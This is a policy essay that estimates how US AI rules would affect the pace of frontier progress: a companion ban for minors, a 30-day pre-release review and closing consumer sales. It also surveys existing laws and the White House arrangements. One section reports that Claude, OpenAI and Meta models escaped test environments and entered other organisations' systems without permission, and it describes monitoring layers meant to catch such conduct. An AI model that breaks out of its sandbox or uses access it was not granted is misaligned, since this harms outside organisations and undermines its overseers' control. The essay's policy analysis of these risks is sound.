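The United States has about 21 million people aged 13 to 17. Suppose one in twenty pays $10 a month for an AI companion. That is probably an overestimate, since most of Character.AI's users paid nothing. Banning AI companions for minors would then remove about $126 million of sales a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales were running at about $100 billion a year in July, so even at an elasticity of 1 the ban would slow progress by less than half a day a year. Most of the lost sales would also be at companion companies that don't build frontier models, and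 one of them, Character.AI, has already shut out minors.

Age checks could cost more than the ban itself. OpenAI's consumer revenue is about $12 billion a year, and if adults who left rather than prove their age accounted for 1 per cent of it, the company would lose $120 million a year. If they accounted for 10 per cent, progress would slow by about four days a year at an elasticity of 1. The definition of a companion therefore matters a great deal. Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates have called the GUARD Act's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors*.

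The ban would have little effect through the other routes. Anthropic's terms already require users to be adults, and teenagers' chats with companion chatbots do little to improve a model at science or programming. Developers would, however, learn less about how chatbots affect teenagers. The ban might take a larger share of revenue from MiniMax, a Chinese rival, than from any American frontier developer, because companion apps supplied about a third of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to its prospectus.

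### A 30-day wait before any general release

During a 30-day wait, staff and vetted testers use the new model while customers keep paying for the old one. For the earlier example of a model that earns $6 billion, the wait costs about $60 million if every rival waits too. That is 1 per cent of the model's earnings and would slow progress by one to four days a year. If a rival still releases its model on the original date, the wait costs $500 million and slows progress by 8 to 30 days a year. The closest rivals that would not have to wait are Chinese and several months behind, so the true effect for the United States is probably between these estimates.

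Developers could do some of their own testing while they wait for a government review. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it, so a 30-day review might have fitted into that period.

A longer wait would have a much larger effect. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, describes a May draft of the president's June order that allowed 90 days for government review. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. Trump dropped the draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, and the final order allowed 30 days. If a rival arrives on its original date, the model in the example loses a quarter of its earnings under a 90-day wait, and progress slows by 25 to 91 days a year. Sacks therefore had a much stronger case against the draft than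 he would have against the final order.

A wait before deployment also delays copying. If 30 per cent of Chinese progress comes from copying American models, a month's delay adds about nine days to the American lead, but only once. Customers would instead see the lead shrink, because American models would reach them a month later while Chinese ones arrived on time.

### Closing the consumer market

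If American developers lost a fifth of their expected sales, their progress would slow by about 20 days a year at the lower elasticity and 73 at the higher one. Reusing the chips that had served consumers would initially recover 11 to 21 days a year, so the net loss over the first year would range from almost nothing to about two months. The gain from the chips would fade after that.

Losing consumers' chats as training data would mainly hurt the models' everyday conversation, and to some extent coding agents.

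The effect on rivals depends on whether people could still use foreign chatbots. Ending consumer accounts might stop a tenth of copying, which would add about 11 days a year to the lead. But if Chinese developers, who together sell $5 billion, gained a tenth of OpenAI's consumer sales (about $1.2 billion a year), their progress would speed up by about 20 days a year, even at the lower elasticity. A rule that closed the market only to American companies could therefore do as much harm by helping their rivals as by cutting their own budgets.

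These figures apply if developers lose consumers everywhere. A law that closed only the American market would have a smaller effect, because most of ChatGPT's users live in other countries.

The table estimates each effect in days of progress where possible and describes it otherwise. M marks entries whose main figure comes from company accounts, experiments or data on other industries, and A marks entries that depend mainly on an assumption. Nobody has directly measured the effect of any of these rules on frontier progress.

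| Route | Companion ban for minors | 30-day wait before general release | No consumer sales, business sales open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Less than half a day a year slower (A) | 1 to 30 days a year slower (A) | 20 to 73 days a year slower (M) |
| Data | No noticeable effect (A) | Reactions to the new model arrive a month late (A) | Worse everyday conversation, little loss of knowledge (M) |
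| Learning from use | Less evidence about teenagers (A) | Rare faults appear up to a month later (A) | Cheaper answers arrive 5 to 112 days later, once (M) |
| Compute | No noticeable effect (A) | Little change (A) | 11 to 21 days a year faster, for about a year (A) |
| Rivals | Slight loss for MiniMax (M) | Lead grows by about 9 days, once (A) | Lead grows by 11 days a year or shrinks by 20 (A) |
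| Overall effect on American progress | Too small to detect | Probably one to three weeks a year slower | Little change to two months slower in the first year, then 20 to 73 days a year slower |
| Time lag | None | Sales fall at once, research budgets within a year | Freed chips help within months, lost revenue outweighs them after about a year |

### What existing rules regulate

Most existing rules cover what companies sell and largely leave research alone.

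| Rule | What it regulates | Models used only inside the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems and models on the European market | Mostly exempt | In force since 2024, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Not covered | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Developers must assess and report risks | In force since January 2026 |
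| GUARD Act | Companions for minors, and what chatbots must disclose | Not covered | Passed a Senate committee in April 2026, awaiting a full Senate vote at the end of June |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Voluntary review before release | Framework finished in August 2026 but not published by 10 September |
| White House accord | Companies that train and deploy frontier models | Covered, voluntarily | Signed 29 September 2026 |

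The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product it sells and do not affect people's rights. But a developer must still notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 calculations in training, which could be months before its release.

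SB 243 regulates companion chatbots but does not ban anyone from using them. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue.

SB 53 covers more of what happens inside AI companies. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and it places stricter duties on those that earn more than $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish their safety procedures and regularly send California a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in their own use of models. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the law as transparency legislation. It gives state officials information about the risks but no power to stop a company from training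 or releasing a model.

The GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office. Congress has had trouble agreeing on such rules. The House passed a package of children's online safety bills on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee approved four competing proposals, some on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

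The White House's arrangements are harder to describe because much of them is secret. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the president ordered the National Security Agency to decide which models can hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first. The order bars using this scheme to create a mandatory licence.

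The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the model itself private (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, August 2026). Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so they would gain a month on their closed American competitors with each release.

The September accord, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, covers training as well as release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

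### Risks inside the laboratory

One criticism of deployment rules is that a model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. A ban on consumer sales would not have prevented these incidents, because the models were running in the companies' own tests.

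Amodei's proposals have moved towards this criticism. In June he wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of models that posed unacceptable risks in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. In November he proposed that the government should also be able to block the training and internal use of frontier models that endanger the public, with a defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

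Lifland supports giving the government this power, but expects disputes over individual decisions because nobody can yet assess the risks reliably. His group would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than risk.

The power could also slow research much more than a limit on sales. In the earlier example, barring half of Anthropic's researchers from the best model for a year delayed progress by about 36 days. Barring all of them would delay it by about 73 days, as much as the highest estimate for losing a fifth of all sales. This is an advantage for people who want to slow the frontier, but it gives those who want to keep a national lead a reason to use the power rarely or to seek similar limits abroad.

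Defenders of deployment rules can reply that these rules were never meant to stop an agent from escaping a test. A law on AI companions protects teenagers from a product they use today, and a review before release can find dangerous hacking abilities before criminals do. These are good reasons to have the rules, but a government with no other rules for frontier models still has none designed to prevent an escape during testing.

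### Does any limit on release starve research?

The opposite criticism is that customers pay for research, so every limit on release weakens the developer. Dean Ball and Sacks both worry about this, but the loss depends greatly on the limit. A companion ban might remove about 0.1 per cent of the leading companies' sales. Closing the whole consumer market would leave OpenAI short of about 11 per cent of what it spends on research and other costs, and investors could cover some of that.

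The criticism is stronger against a permanent limit that also covers businesses. Ball is right that a small group of approved buyers could not support today's spending for long.

The two criticisms are also hard to combine. If limits on release slowed research, they would also slow the development of the models that worry people who fear internal use. If developers can build stronger models without selling them, release limits do little to slow progress but also provide little protection from those models. A government can't assume that a rule slows research when it estimates the safety benefits and that it doesn't when it estimates the economic costs.

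### Protecting consumers and slowing the frontier

A consumer protection rule should be based on the product and who uses it. An old, cheap model can give a suicidal teenager terrible advice, so a rule that covered only the most capable models would miss much of the danger. The rule should apply to small companies and foreign apps as well as to OpenAI, and it does not need to limit how many chips a laboratory uses for research.

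Exemptions can defeat a deployment rule. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products. The exemptions would reduce the companies' costs, but teenagers could move to an exempt chatbot. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes blanket bans and age checks and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This approach would cost developers even less, but it depends on parents using the controls.

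A rule meant to slow frontier progress has to target the models and the chips. It could cap research compute or make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. It should cover internal use and unreleased models, but it could exempt small chatbot companies. Some such rules, like a minimum share of compute for outside customers, would encourage sales. A consumer ban is poorly suited to this purpose because it could at first free chips for the research that the government wants to slow.

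Some people in the industry already separate oversight of frontier models from rules on other AI issues. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a proposal by Google's Kent Walker for an independent body to check audits of frontier models, while lawmakers update existing laws to deal with child safety, copyright and jobs. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) would let federal law override state law on child safety and similar everyday matters, but would leave states free to respond to frontier models as they see fit.

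### The cost of unpredictable rules

A developer can plan for a fixed 30-day review by starting it during its own tests, renting chips for a later date and telling customers when to expect the model. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, gives similar advice. Anthropic had no chance to do any of this before the June order.

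Customers also respond differently to a surprise shutdown. Suppose a customer spends $10 million a year on one developer's models. An 18-day shutdown costs the developer about $500,000 in revenue. If the customer then moves a fifth of its spending to a second supplier in case of another shutdown, the developer loses $2 million every year, even if the government never acts again.

In July, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the order had made some customers, especially in Europe, see a need for fall-back options. Many American companies were also talking more about open models, but the best of these were Chinese, and Washington might ban them. So far the talk has had no obvious effect on Anthropic's sales.

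The August framework should have made the rules clearer, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework's tests and thresholds are classified and that the White House would not publish the unclassified rest. Companies at an August meeting learned the details, but their customers, investors and smaller competitors did not.

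The government may be justified in keeping the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. But it would lose little by publishing how long a review takes, who decides and how a company can appeal. In August the national cyber director and the treasury and commerce secretaries shared the lead, according to 高. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to replace its changing orders with clear public rules. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that a company could refuse a "voluntary" review once the White House saw a national security risk.

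State laws add another kind of uncertainty. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of laws would make compliance harder. OpenAI wants one national standard for frontier models. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. That would protect people better if Congress wrote a weak law, but it would leave companies with more rules to follow. The law firm Pillsbury says a bipartisan draft from June would temporarily override some state AI laws. Companies would then have one set of rules for a few years but could not be sure what would come next, and the data centres they are planning now will operate for much longer.
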